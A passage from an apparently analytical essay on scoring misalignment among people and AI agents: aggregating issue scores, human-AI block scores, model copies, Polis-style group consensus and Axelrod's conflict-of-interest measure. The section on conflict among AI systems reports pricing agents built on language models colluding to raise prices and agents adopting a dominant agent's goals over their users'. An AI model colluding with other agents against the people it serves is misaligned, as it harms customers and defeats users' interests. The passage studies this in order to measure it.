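An analyst who needs the finer detail can group the parts, average within each group and then average over the groups. Putting the two kinds of pedestrian collision in one group brings the score back to 0.21. But the choice of groups also affects the score. If the original eight issues go into two groups, one for the three kinds of collision and one for the five other events, the group averages are 0.39 and 0.10 and the overall score is 0.25. The analyst should therefore choose the groups, like the list of issues, before looking at any scores.

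### Total conflict and concentrated conflict

Even with a fair list, an average can't show whether the conflict is spread evenly or concentrated on one issue. Suppose Ruth and Dennis conflict completely on both milk and complaints, and Ruth's weights for the two issues are the same as Dennis's and add up to 1. If both issues have a weight of 0.5, the pair score is (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 0.5. If milk has a weight of 0.9 and complaints 0.1, the score is (0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 2, also 0.5. Any other split gives the same score.

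One could defend this, since in both cases the owners disagree about everything they care about. But compromise can help them more in one case than in the other. When the issues matter equally, Ruth can have her way on milk and Dennis on complaints, and each gets half of what they want. When milk has a weight of 0.9, whoever loses on milk gets at most a tenth of what they want, even if they win on complaints.

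The average also hides differences in conflict level between issues. Kierans and colleagues simulated populations with one issue at a conflict level of 0.5 and others with three issues at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and found that the scores converged. They correctly conclude that the model captures the aggregate effect of conflict across issues, but a reader cannot tell from an aggregate of 0.5 whether any issue is at 0.75.

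### Weights as exchange rates

The handbook calls the underlying property *compensability*, the possibility of offsetting a disadvantage on one criterion with a large enough advantage on another. Its example is an index that combines inequality, environmental degradation, GDP per person and unemployment. One country has values of 21, 1, 1 and 1, and another has 6 on all four. With equal weights, both average 6, although social conditions in the two countries would be very different.

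Weights don't remove compensability, because in a weighted sum they set the terms of the exchange. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, give a short proof. Suppose an index adds up several indicators, each multiplied by its weight. If a country loses one unit on indicator j, the index falls by j's weight. A gain of S units on indicator r raises the index by S times r's weight. The two changes cancel out when:

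S = weight of j ÷ weight of r

The weights therefore work as exchange rates between indicators, though the people who assign them usually mean to express importance. Munda and Nardo argue that most composite indicators have this mismatch. They point out that in such an index, economic growth can make up for any amount of environmental destruction, and clean air can make up for a loss of drinking water.

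A pair score is also a weighted sum, so the same proof applies. In the car example, the combined weights are 0.70 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.12 for red lights, so the exchange rate is about 5.7. If the conflict over hitting a pedestrian rises by 0.1, a fall of 0.57 in the conflict over red lights cancels it. A pedestrian who rates the importance of being hit at 0.99 hasn't thereby agreed to that trade.

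Munda and Nardo recommend the trade-off method for getting weights that suit a weighted sum. Here, that means trading one issue against another instead of against money. The café's analyst could describe two arrangements to Dennis that differ only on milk and complaints, then adjust one until he doesn't mind which he gets. If he would accept a conflict of 0.5 on milk in return for ending a complete conflict on complaints, milk should have twice the weight of complaints. Each further issue needs another such comparison. Munda and Nardo concede that this is much harder than asking people what is important, and that it works only if the scores are certain, which conflict values rarely are.

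Adding up issues also assumes that the trade-off between any two doesn't depend on the others. The OECD handbook calls this condition preference independence and describes it as very strong. It cites laboratory evidence that the combined harm to plants from several acidifying pollutants is considerably greater than the sum of their separate effects. Conflicts can combine in the same way. Dennis might accept losing to his partners on either the wholesaler's milk or store credit for unhappy customers, but sell his share of the café if he lost on both. A weighted sum of the two conflicts can't represent that, whatever the weights.

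### Other ways of combining issues

Several formulas make a serious conflict more prominent. The table applies them to the vehicle and the pedestrian in five situations. The second-to-last column adds eight issues without conflict, and the last column splits the issue "hitting a pedestrian" into two.

| Method | Conflict on all eight | Only over hitting a pedestrian | Only over the other seven | All eight, list padded | All eight, one split |
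|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Highest issue score | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Number of issues above 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Quadratic mean | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Sum divided by total weight | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The highest issue score resists both padding and splitting, and it puts the danger to the pedestrian first. However, it would stay at 0.70 even if engineers resolved all seven of the other conflicts, so it can't measure progress on them.

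Counting the issues above a threshold is easy to explain, but the result depends on the threshold the analyst chooses. When the two agents conflict on everything, one issue scores above 0.5 and three score above 0.2. Counting issues above 0.5 also treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 as equally bad. The handbook similarly criticizes indexes that count how many of a country's indicators are well above average.

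The quadratic mean squares the issue scores, averages the squares and takes the square root. Squaring makes large scores count for more, so a conflict over hitting pedestrians alone (0.25) now ranks above a conflict over the seven other issues (0.15). The quadratic mean also distinguishes Ruth and Dennis's two situations, giving 0.50 when the issues matter equally and 0.64 when milk has most of the weight. But padding still lowers the result, and splitting still raises it.

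Dividing by the total combined weight, instead of the number of issues, gives the share of that weight that is on issues where the pair conflicts. Adding issues with a weight of 0 then has no effect. (The 0.68 in the table assumes a combined weight of 0.1 for each added issue.) But the result no longer depends on how much the pair cares in total, so two agents with a weight of 0.01 for everything would also score 1.00 if they conflicted on every issue. The seven minor conflicts also still score worse than the one over hitting a pedestrian, because the combined weights haven't changed.

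The geometric mean is a popular remedy for compensability, but it makes the problem worse in a misalignment score. The handbook suggests it as a compromise because it penalises a very low value on any indicator. The country with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 then gets 2.14, while the other keeps its 6. That works when high values are good. On a misalignment score, high values are bad, so any issue with little conflict sharply lowers the overall score. Dividing the handbook's values by 25 gives one set of issue scores of 0.84, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, and another of four scores of 0.24. Both sets have a plain average of 0.24, but the geometric mean of the first is only 0.09. A single issue without conflict would bring the whole score down to 0.

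The analyst can avoid this by subtracting each issue score from 1, taking the geometric mean of the results and subtracting that from 1. The set with one severe conflict then gets 0.39, while the even set stays at 0.24. For the vehicle and the pedestrian, the result is 0.25 with conflict on all eight issues and 0.14 with conflict only over hitting a pedestrian. This method therefore behaves somewhat like the quadratic mean, but it is harder to explain, and I see little reason to prefer it.

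Munda and Nardo want a more radical change wherever weights are meant to represent importance. They recommend rules in the tradition of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, which compare options two at a time. In the simplest version, an analyst choosing between two car designs asks which design has less conflict with pedestrians on each issue, then adds up the weights of the issues each design wins. In this example, the first design conflicts with pedestrians only over hitting them, and the second only over the remaining seven issues. With the pedestrian's weights, the second design wins by 0.99 to 0.51.

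This method produces a ranking rather than a score, and it ignores the size of each difference, so reducing a conflict from 0.9 to 0.89 counts as much as removing it. With three or more designs, the comparisons can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Other issues can also together outweigh a serious one. If the analyst uses the combined weights, the first design wins by 1.00 to 0.70.

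### Choosing how much the worst conflict counts

The plain average, the quadratic mean and the highest issue score belong to one family. The analyst raises the issue scores to a power p, averages them and takes the p-th root. This gives the plain average when p is 1 and the quadratic mean when p is 2, and it approaches the highest issue score as p grows without limit. A higher p makes the largest scores count for more. With conflict on all eight issues, the vehicle and the pedestrian get 0.21 when p is 1, 0.29 when it is 2, 0.36 when it is 3 and 0.57 when it is 10. Their highest issue score is 0.70.

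The family also appears in research on how to choose values for an AI system when people's values differ. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) look for the single set of values closest to everyone's own. To measure distance, they take the gap between the proposed consensus and each person's position on each value, raise it to the power p, multiply it by that person's social weight, add up the results and take the p-th root. With p = 1, the consensus favours the majority, and they call it utilitarian. With an infinite p, only the largest gap matters, so the consensus moves towards whoever is furthest from it, and they call it egalitarian.

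The choice of p can reverse the answer. In one test, Lera-Leri and colleagues used data from the European Values Study to combine the preferences of 34 countries between religiosity and permissiveness, weighting each country by its population.

| p | Preference for religiosity | Preference for permissiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| 3 | 0.521 | 0.479 |
| Infinite | 0.580 | 0.420 |

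Germany, France and Great Britain, which prefer permissiveness, dominate when p is low because they have large populations. Georgia, which has the most extreme preference for religiosity (0.94), gains influence as p rises. When p is infinite, the population weights drop out of the formula.

A very high p can also discard most of the information. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the rankings of five values by 795 residents of a Dutch municipality who had taken part in a consultation on energy policy. At infinite p, all five values tied for third place, because third is halfway between the most extreme rankings. The results at lower p showed that residents tended to rank two of the values above the rest.

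The data don't determine which p is right. Lera-Leri and colleagues advise calculating the consensus at many values of p and checking whether each one is closer to the utilitarian or the egalitarian result. The switch came near p = 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. The same exponent may therefore favour the majority in one dataset and the minority in another. Always using p = 2 would be simple, but it wouldn't have the same meaning in every dataset.

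Their method produces a consensus rather than measuring conflict, so only its mathematics carries over to a misalignment score. Lera-Leri and colleagues also apply p to people and values together, so an infinite p picks out one person's gap on one value. A misalignment analyst can use one rule for issues and another for agents, but then the order of the steps matters. In the café example without weights, averaging over pairs and then taking the highest issue score gives 0.67, for milk. Taking each pair's worst conflict (1, 0.4 and 1) and then averaging over pairs gives 0.80. Either result could be called the "worst conflict", so the analyst has to specify which one is reported.

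Another way to protect serious concerns is to make the penalty for a compromise rise steeply with the weight. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, object that a single consensus may represent nobody well, and their method lets people form groups around several agreements instead. To calculate a person's penalty under an agreement, they take the distance between the agreement and the person's own position on each value, divide it by 1 minus the person's weight for that value, and square the result. A distance of one point gives a penalty of 2.04 at a weight of 0.3, 6.25 at 0.6 and 100 at 0.9. As the weight approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit, which comes close to giving the person a veto. That would suit a pedestrian's view on collisions, but it also makes the result extremely sensitive to small errors in high weights and gives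 people a strong reason to exaggerate their weights.

### The case for a plain average

Kierans and colleagues say they use the plain average because it treats every issue equally, so the importance weights alone determine how much each one counts. That holds only if nobody can split issues or pad the list. They also write that the score is intuitive because equal increases and decreases "cancel out". In the shopping example, if groceries improved from 0.09 to 0 and household goods worsened from 0.42 to 0.51, the overall score would stay at 0.26. This is a strength only if the customer would accept that trade.

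The average has practical advantages that they don't mention. The analyst gets the same answer whether they average over pairs or issues first. The contributions of the issues add up exactly to the total, so a reader can see that hitting a pedestrian accounts for 41% of the score when the two agents conflict on everything. The average also has no exponent or threshold that people could dispute.

The plain average is also the least sensitive of the simpler methods to a single bad estimate. If there is conflict on all eight issues, and the conflict value for hitting a pedestrian should have been 0.5 instead of 1, correcting it lowers the plain average by about a fifth, the quadratic mean by a third and the highest issue score by half. Many conflict values are rough judgements, so the worst conflict that a method highlights will sometimes be the result of a bad estimate.

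The average makes most sense where the parties could trade one issue for another. Ruth might give way on milk in return for a more generous refund policy, and a measure that lets the two offset each other would reflect that trade. But no amount of agreement about stop signs makes up for a collision. The OECD handbook similarly advises against both weighted sums and geometric means if the analyst decides that gains on one dimension can't make up for losses on another.

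### What to report

The issue profile should come first, because it is the only one of these options that doesn't combine issues. The handbook also recommends breaking composite indicators down into their parts. In its example of a technology index, Finland is very strong in human skills, while Japan is strong in creating technology but weaker in skills. Their overall ranks alone would not show this. A profile of hundreds of issues would be unreadable, so an analyst with a long list can sort it by score, print the top, and put the full list in an appendix.

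Each line of the profile should show the conflict value beside the weighted score. The vehicle and the pedestrian can conflict completely over red lights and still score only 0.12, because the pedestrian hardly cares about the issue. Without the conflict value, a reader might mistake this for a mild disagreement.

After the profile, I would report the plain average, the number of issues it covers, and the largest conflict between two agents.

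| | Shopping | Car, conflict on all eight | Car, only over hitting a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over issues | 0.26 (2 issues) | 0.21 (8 issues) | 0.09 (8 issues) |
| Highest issue score | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Largest weighted conflict between two agents | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| That conflict's share of the total | 45% | 41% | 100% |

The third row matters most for the shopping app. Even the app's highest issue score, 0.42, is an average of the customer's conflict and two milder ones. The retailer can see what to fix when the 0.70 is listed with its agents and issue (the customer and the recommender system, on household goods).

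Where a conflict could injure someone, the analyst should also set a limit for that issue before measuring. For example, a city testing self-driving cars might refuse any vehicle if, on the issue of avoiding collisions, its conflict value with pedestrians exceeds 0.05, whatever its average. The limit should apply to the conflict value rather than the weighted score, because giving the vehicle a low weight would reduce the score without making anyone safer.

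If the list of issues changes between two measurements, the analyst should recalculate the earlier score with the new list. If the old data don't cover the new issues, a fair comparison uses only the issues on both lists.

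## Separating people from AI systems in the score

A misalignment score depends on whom the analyst counts, so it can change even when nobody's goals do. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues showed this for contention, using two 2014 Pew Research Center surveys on the same 13 scientific topics. One survey covered 2,002 American adults and the other about 3,700 members of a large American scientific association. Contention over evolution, climate change and the use of animals in research was high among the public and low among the scientists. Contention over offshore drilling, fracking and biofuel was similar in the two groups.

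Evolution showed the widest gap. Among the scientists, 98% said that humans and other living things have evolved over time, while 31% of the public said that they have existed in their present form since the beginning. If everyone else in the public survey accepted evolution, two randomly chosen members of the public would disagree 43% of the time and two scientists 4% of the time. A scientist and a member of the public would disagree 32% of the time, so members of the public would disagree with scientists less often than with one another. (Evolution is a question of fact rather than a goal, but the arithmetic is the same.)

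The score also depends on who counts as having a stance. Contention over the 2016 US presidential election was 0.89 among voters and 0.31 once non-voters were included. The formula gives 0.89 if everyone who voted for a candidate other than Clinton or Trump counts as having no stance. Leaving those voters out would raise contention to almost 1.00, because Clinton won about 48% of the vote and Trump about 46%. Utah had nearly the lowest contention of any state when only Clinton and Trump were listed, and the highest when third-party candidates were added. Evan McMullin, an independent, won 21.3% of the vote there, and his supporters count as conflicting with every other candidate's supporters only if he is on the list.

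Dori-Hacohen and colleagues found a similar difference in daily tweets about the election. Contention was consistently high among tweets that took a side. Among all tweets, it had small peaks on debate days and a much larger one on election day. The first measure shows how divided the participants were, while the second also reflects how many people were talking about the election.

Two populations can each be united and still conflict with each other. In the Brexit referendum, 95.9% of voters in Gibraltar chose to remain, so contention there was 0.16. Suppose a town of the same size had voted 95.9% to leave. Its contention would also be 0.16, but the contention of the two places combined would be 1.00. The same can happen with people and AI systems, and an analyst who measures each group separately will miss the conflict between them.

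### Three block scores

A block score is an issue score computed over pairs of one kind. With h people and m AI agents, there are h × (h − 1) ÷ 2 human–human pairs, h × m human–AI pairs and m × (m − 1) ÷ 2 AI–AI pairs. The issue score is the average of the three block scores, weighted by their numbers of pairs:

issue score = (human–human score × human–human pairs + human–AI score × human–AI pairs + AI–AI score × AI–AI pairs) ÷ all pairs

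The café has one human–human pair and two human–AI pairs. On milk, without importance weights, the human–human score is 1 and the human–AI score is 0.5, since the assistant agrees with Ruth and conflicts with Dennis. The issue score is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 3, or 0.67. On complaints, the human–human score is 0 and the human–AI score is 0.4, so the issue score is 0.27. The issue score for milk is more than twice the score for complaints, but the human–AI scores are almost the same. The café has only one AI agent, so its AI–AI score is undefined, and the analyst should leave that cell blank rather than enter a 0.

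In larger populations, the blocks can be very unequal in size. The table below shows 900 people and 100 AI agents in three situations, with two mutually exclusive goals and every weight set to 1.

| Block | Share of pairs | People unanimous, every AI opposes them | People split evenly, every AI on one side | People and AIs both split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human–human | 81% | 0 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
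| Human–AI | 18% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI–AI | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.505 |
| **All pairs** | 100% | **0.180** | **0.495** | **0.501** |

When the people are unanimous, the pooled score of 0.18 suggests broad agreement, even though every person conflicts with every AI agent. A population of 1,000 people with 100 dissenters would also score 0.18, so the pooled score can't distinguish a dissenting human minority from a group of AI agents that conflicts with every person.

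When the people are evenly split, the pooled score falls slightly if all the AI agents join one side, because the agents then agree with one another. The human–AI score stays the same, because half of the human–AI pairs conflict whether the agents are evenly split or all on one side. So whenever the human–human score is high, the analyst has to calculate the human–AI score separately for each camp of people. If the agents are evenly split, the score is 0.5 for both camps. If they all join one side, it is 0 for that camp and 1 for the other, whose 450 members conflict with every AI agent they meet.

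In the self-driving car example, the low importance weights already reduce the scores. Pooling reduces them further because Kierans and colleagues include no conflict between two pedestrians or between two vehicles. If a vehicle and a pedestrian conflict completely on all eight issues, their pair score is 0.21. The pooled score is at most 0.11, with 500 of each, and drops to 0.04 with 900 pedestrians and 100 vehicles, even though each vehicle is just as dangerous to a pedestrian.

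### How many agents is one model?

A company can run a thousand copies of an assistant as easily as ten. Kierans and colleagues note that it is easy to add agents to any category and recalculate, but they don't give a rule for how many to add. The number added has a large effect on the pooled score. In the next table, 900 people all have the same goal and every copy of an assistant has the opposite goal.

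| Copies of the assistant | Pooled score | Human–AI score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 900 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 9,000 | 0.17 | 1 |

Beyond 900 copies of the assistant, the pooled score falls because most pairs are two copies that agree with each other. A vendor could therefore improve the score by running more copies of the assistant that everyone objects to.

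A related rule comes from research on *bridging*, the search for proposals that win support from people who usually disagree. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) requires a measure to be *homogeneous*, meaning that replacing every voter with the same number of copies leaves the result unchanged. Contention meets this requirement because the same person can be drawn twice. The misalignment score meets it only approximately. If the café had two copies of each agent, its score for milk would fall from 0.67 to 0.53. Homogeneity doesn't settle what to do when only the number of AI systems grows, because that changes their share of the population.

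The human–AI score stays the same if every AI agent gets the same number of copies, but the AI–AI score doesn't. Two models with mutually exclusive goals have an AI–AI score of 1. With 50 copies of each, the score falls to 0.505, although the models' goals conflict as much as before.

The AI–AI score should therefore count copies with the same model, instructions and user as one agent, and count copies that act for different parties separately. In the earthquake relief example from *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, the charity's agent prefers to send aid where the need is greatest, and each government's agent prefers to put its own citizens first. These agents would have different goals even if they all ran on the same model.

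Copies with identical instructions can also disagree. If an assistant recommends the farm's milk in 60% of calls and the wholesaler's in 40%, two independent calls will disagree 48% of the time. Recording only the most frequent answer would hide that disagreement, so an analyst who counts the copies as one agent should report the disagreement separately.

### Equal chances and unequal reach

The misalignment score gives every agent the same chance of being drawn. Kierans and colleagues mention that future work could draw some agents more often or scale up parts of the population, but they advise against it because the model is meant to help align AI more fairly. This is a good reason when the agents are people, because drawing influential people more often would make the score less sensitive to conflicts that affect everyone else.

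For AI systems, equal chances of being drawn are harder to defend. Suppose 10,000 customers of a café chain have complaints, and all of them want refunds. One assistant deals with 9,000 of them and gives refunds. A second deals with the other 1,000 and always refuses. If both assistants have the same chance of being drawn, the human–AI score is 0.5. But only a tenth of customers deal with the assistant that conflicts with them, so 0.1 better describes what happens to them. If the assistants swapped workloads, the score would still be 0.5, but the share of customers in conflict would rise to 0.9.

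The analyst can fix this by first drawing a person, with equal chances, and then drawing an AI system that affects that person. Each person still counts once, and each AI system counts in proportion to its reach. The draw should include people who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as the neighbour woken by the 4 a.m. delivery. A score that gives each AI system an equal chance is still worth reporting for comparing the products themselves, since a rarely used assistant may become popular next year.

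Power is harder to include than reach. Kierans and colleagues leave hierarchy and power out of their model. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues noted that some people's opinions spread much further than others', but left this "loudness" or "influence" to future work. Influence can even lower a score. If ten agents split five against five on an issue, the score is 0.56. If one of them then persuades the five opponents to change sides, the score falls to 0. It would fall by the same amount if the five had changed their minds after considering better evidence.

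Importance weights measure how much an agent cares about an issue, so power alone is not a reason to raise them. An assistant can control every order while having almost nothing at stake. It would be clearer to add a column to the issue profile showing who decides each issue and who can reverse the decision. For milk, the entry might read "the assistant orders, and either owner can cancel before noon". A human–AI score of 0.5 is less worrying when the owners can cancel than when the order is final.

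### Conflict among AI systems

With 900 people and 100 AI agents, a change from complete agreement to complete conflict among the AI agents moves the pooled score by only 0.01, but the conflict can have much larger consequences than that suggests. In the relief example, all four agents have the goal of delivering aid effectively, but they must negotiate over airspace, routes and supplies. The governments may also want political leverage, and the logistics firm wants to keep costs down. If the agents can't agree, the aid may arrive late, even if each agent faithfully represents the organisation it works for.

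*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* separates alignment among AI agents on a task from alignment with users' preferences and alignment with human values, and argues that one kind can worsen another. Agents rewarded for collaboration may adopt the dominant agent's objectives at the expense of what their users want. AI agents that compete may also collude more easily. The paper cites an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents built on language models set prices above competitive levels without being told to collude.

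A low AI–AI score is therefore not always desirable. Suppose three customers want cheap coffee and four cafés each use a pricing agent. The conflict values below are invented.

| | Agents compete | Agents collude |
|---|---|---|
| Human–human score | 0 | 0 |
| Human–AI score | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| AI–AI score | 1 | 0 |
| **Pooled score** | **0.43** | **0.43** |

When the agents compete for customers, they conflict completely with one another, and prices stay low. When they collude, they conflict with the customers instead. The pooled score is the same in both cases because the decrease in the AI–AI block exactly offsets the increase in the human–AI block. An analyst should read the AI–AI and human–AI scores together, and shouldn't set a target for the first without considering the second.

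Most of the risks the paper describes come from studies of human groups, such as those on conformity, leadership and cheating under pressure. It's uncertain how far they apply to AI agents. The pricing experiment is more direct evidence, but it covers only one kind of task. The paper also calls for metrics designed for AI agents that interact. Block scores can help if the analyst records the agents' goals when each agent works alone and again after they have worked together. If the AI–AI score falls while the human–AI score rises, the agents have converged on something that people don't want.

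### Splitting people into groups

The same method works for any division of the population, such as by age, region or income. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues found that contention over the death penalty was higher among Black and Hispanic Americans than in other groups, and higher among Democrats. These figures show how divided each group is, but not whether any two groups are on opposite sides. Measuring disagreement between two groups requires a score for pairs with one member from each.

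The number of blocks grows quickly with the number of groups. Five groups of people and one group of AI systems form 21 blocks, six within groups and 15 between them. An analyst who mainly wants to know whom an AI system serves badly needs only the five blocks that pair a group of people with the AI systems. Each block's score should appear with the number of people it is based on, because a score from a dozen respondents could easily be due to chance.

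Averaging these five scores by group size would hide small groups again. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) proposes a formula that lets an analyst choose how much protection small or dissatisfied groups get. Each group's agreement with a proposal counts with this weight:

weight = e^(α × (lowest agreement in any group − this group's agreement)) × (group size)^β

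Here β controls how much a group's size matters, and α controls how much extra weight goes to the groups that agree least. Agreement is 1 minus the human–AI score. Suppose 90% of customers belong to a group whose agreement with an assistant is 0.9, and 10% belong to a group whose agreement is 0.2. Dividing by the total weight gives the following results.

| α | β | What counts | Combined agreement |
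|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Each group in proportion to its size | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.5 | Each group by the square root of its size | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0 | Mostly the group that agrees least | 0.22 |
| Infinite | 0 | Only the group that agrees least | 0.20 |

The assistant can look good or terrible depending on the settings, so the analyst should choose them before seeing the data. Reporting 0.9 and 0.2 side by side avoids the choice, and with two groups there is little reason to do anything else.

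### Giving one group the power to lower the score

Polis, an open-source web application for large public discussions, uses a different method to protect minorities. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. Taiwan used it to discuss the regulation of Uber. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain, the software places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and then divides them into two to five opinion groups. For each statement, it estimates every group's agreement and multiplies the results:

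group's agreement = (votes to agree + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

group-informed consensus = the product of all the groups' agreement

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted yet. Suppose 90 customers and 10 staff vote on when the café should open.

| Proposal | Customers who agree | Staff who agree | Overall support | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
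| Open at six | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.99 × 0.08 = 0.08 |
| Open at seven | 63 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.46 |

A simple vote favours opening at six, but that proposal's consensus is close to 0 because all the staff oppose it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the measure is designed this way to counter the tyranny of the majority. The added votes weaken the effect for very small groups. If there were only two staff, both opposed, their agreement would be 0.25 instead of 0.08.

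An analyst can apply this to AI systems by treating the system's goal as the statement and having groups of people vote on it. If 900 people are evenly split and every AI agent is on one side, one camp's agreement with the AI agents is 1 and the other's is 0, so the product is 0. If the AI agents are evenly split too, the product is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Both figures leave out the added votes. The product therefore separates two situations whose pooled scores were nearly equal, at 0.495 and 0.501. The AI systems shouldn't form a voting group, because they could then lower the score of any goal that people wanted but the AI systems didn't.

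The product also depends on how many groups there are. If 75% of every group agrees, the consensus is 0.56 with two groups and 0.24 with five. Remesh, another platform for public discussion, avoids this by taking the lowest approval rate in any group. It usually uses groups chosen in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project. Blair and colleagues show that the two methods can give different results for the same level of support. Suppose 60 out of 100 people approve of a proposal, and the population is split into a group of 70 and a group of 30.

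| Who approves | Approval rates | Product (Polis) | Lowest rate (Remesh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 of the 70 and 18 of the 30 | 60% and 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 of the 70 and all of the 30 | 43% and 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The product favours equal numbers of supporters from each group, while the lowest rate favours equal proportions. The lowest rate is easier to interpret for judging an AI system, because it belongs to a group the analyst can name.

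Both methods rely on a single division into groups. The Computational Democracy Project warns that group-informed consensus can vary significantly with the groups chosen, and Blair and colleagues found an example in a survey of 2,836 voters during the 2007 French presidential election. Voters could approve of any number of the 12 candidates. François Bayrou, a centrist, had the approval of 47% of them, spread across the political spectrum, but the Polis method ranked him 11th. Blair and colleagues also hid some of the votes to imitate real Polis discussions, where the typical participant votes on few statements. When they simulated how Polis chooses which statements to show, and few votes were left, the rankings tended to run opposite to those from the full data. Their version formed the groups once, at the end, whereas Polis updates them as votes come in, so the live system might do better.

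Their alternative is to divide people by how they voted on each other statement in turn, score the proposal for each division and average the scores. A misalignment analyst can do the same with the record of goals. To assess the assistant's refund policy, the analyst would compare how much it conflicts with customers who want the farm's milk and with those who want the wholesaler's, then with those who want the café to open at six and those who want seven, and so on through the list. One of the measures that Blair and colleagues recommend uses the share of issues on which two people differ. That share equals an unweighted pair score when different goals are mutually exclusive.

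The result no longer depends on one set of groups, but it does depend on the list of issues. The average can also hide the one division that matters. If the assistant treats customers equally across nine divisions but badly fails one side of the tenth, the analyst should report the tenth by name.

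## Measures based on payoffs and possible agreements

Two people who want opposite things on every issue can still both do well. In the earlier case, Ruth gives milk a weight of 0.9 and complaints 0.1, while Dennis does the reverse. With complete conflict on both issues, their weighted pair score is 0.3. But if Ruth chooses the supplier and Dennis writes the complaints policy, each gets 0.9 of what they want.

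They could easily miss this trade. If they settle milk by a coin toss in March and complaints by another in April, each can expect only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. To trade, they have to discuss both issues together, know roughly what the other cares about, and trust each other to keep the second half of the bargain.

The score doesn't show whether a good trade exists. If both owners give both issues a weight of 0.3, the score is again 0.3, but if each wins one issue, each gets half of what they want. The issue profile is also the same, with complete conflict and a weighted score of 0.3 on each issue. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst needs to know which outcomes are possible and how much each party values them. Game theorists call these values *payoffs*, and several measures use them instead of pairs of goals.

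### Axelrod's conflict of interest

The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed one such measure in 1967 and developed it in a book three years later. It rests on the set of agreements that two parties could reach. Hausken (2007), in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*, sets out the calculation, which has four steps:

1. Find what each party gets if they don't agree.
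2. Find the best payoff each party could hope for.
3. Draw a rectangle with these two points at opposite corners. It contains every pair of demands the parties could make.
4. Work out what share of the rectangle no agreement can satisfy. That share is the conflict of interest.

Suppose the café can't open until Ruth and Dennis agree, so both get 0 without an agreement, and each could get at most 1. The trade satisfies any pair of demands up to 0.9 each, which covers 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the rectangle, so their conflict of interest is 0.19. The table compares this with three other sets of weights, again with complete conflict on both issues.

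| Ruth's weights (milk, complaints) | Dennis's weights | Weighted score | Share of what they want after a trade (Ruth, Dennis) | Axelrod's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 |

Axelrod's measure separates the first and last rows, which have the same weighted score. It also separates the two middle rows, because someone has to lose almost everything when both owners care mainly about milk. If the owners can toss a coin to choose between agreements, more demands become attainable on average. The measure then falls to 0.10 in the first row and 0.50 in the others, so it no longer separates the middle rows.

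Because the measure is a ratio of two areas, doubling all of Dennis's payoffs doesn't change it. The analyst therefore doesn't have to decide whether Dennis cares more than Ruth does, which was a serious difficulty with importance weights. But this also means a trivial quarrel can score as high as a bitter one, as the second and fourth rows show.

One of Hausken's several objections is that the measure can be affected by irrelevant outcomes, ones that neither player could get the other to accept. In one of his examples, the players can agree on payoffs of 4 and 3 or of 3 and 4, and they get 1 and 2 if they don't agree. If the best either can hope for is 4, the conflict of interest is 1/6. It rises to 2/3 if the game also contains unacceptable outcomes that would give the first player 6 or the second player 5. An analyst should therefore base each party's best hope only on outcomes it could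 realistically pursue.

The payoffs without an agreement are more contentious. If they fall from 1 and 2 to 0 for both players, the 1/6 drops to 1/16, so a worse breakdown lowers the measured conflict. Axelrod reasoned that people hold out more readily when they lose little by it. Hausken argues the opposite, that you press harder when a breakdown would badly hurt your opponent, because you can expect them to give in. I think Axelrod was measuring how far the parties' interests diverge, while Hausken wants to predict how often they will fight. Axelrod's version is closer to a misalignment score, but the analyst should report the no-agreement payoffs beside it. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a low figure reflects a good compromise or a terrible alternative.

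### Two cars and one fast road

People increasingly leave such bargains to AI systems, which may fail to reach a good one even if they want exactly what their users want. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study situations in which each person delegates to one AI system and the systems then interact. In their example, two self-driving cars can each take the autobahn or a beachfront road. The autobahn is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront 2, but congestion costs each car 3 if both take the autobahn and 2 if both take the beachfront. One car's payoffs are therefore:

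| | Other car takes the autobahn | Other car takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **This car takes the autobahn** | 3 | 6 |
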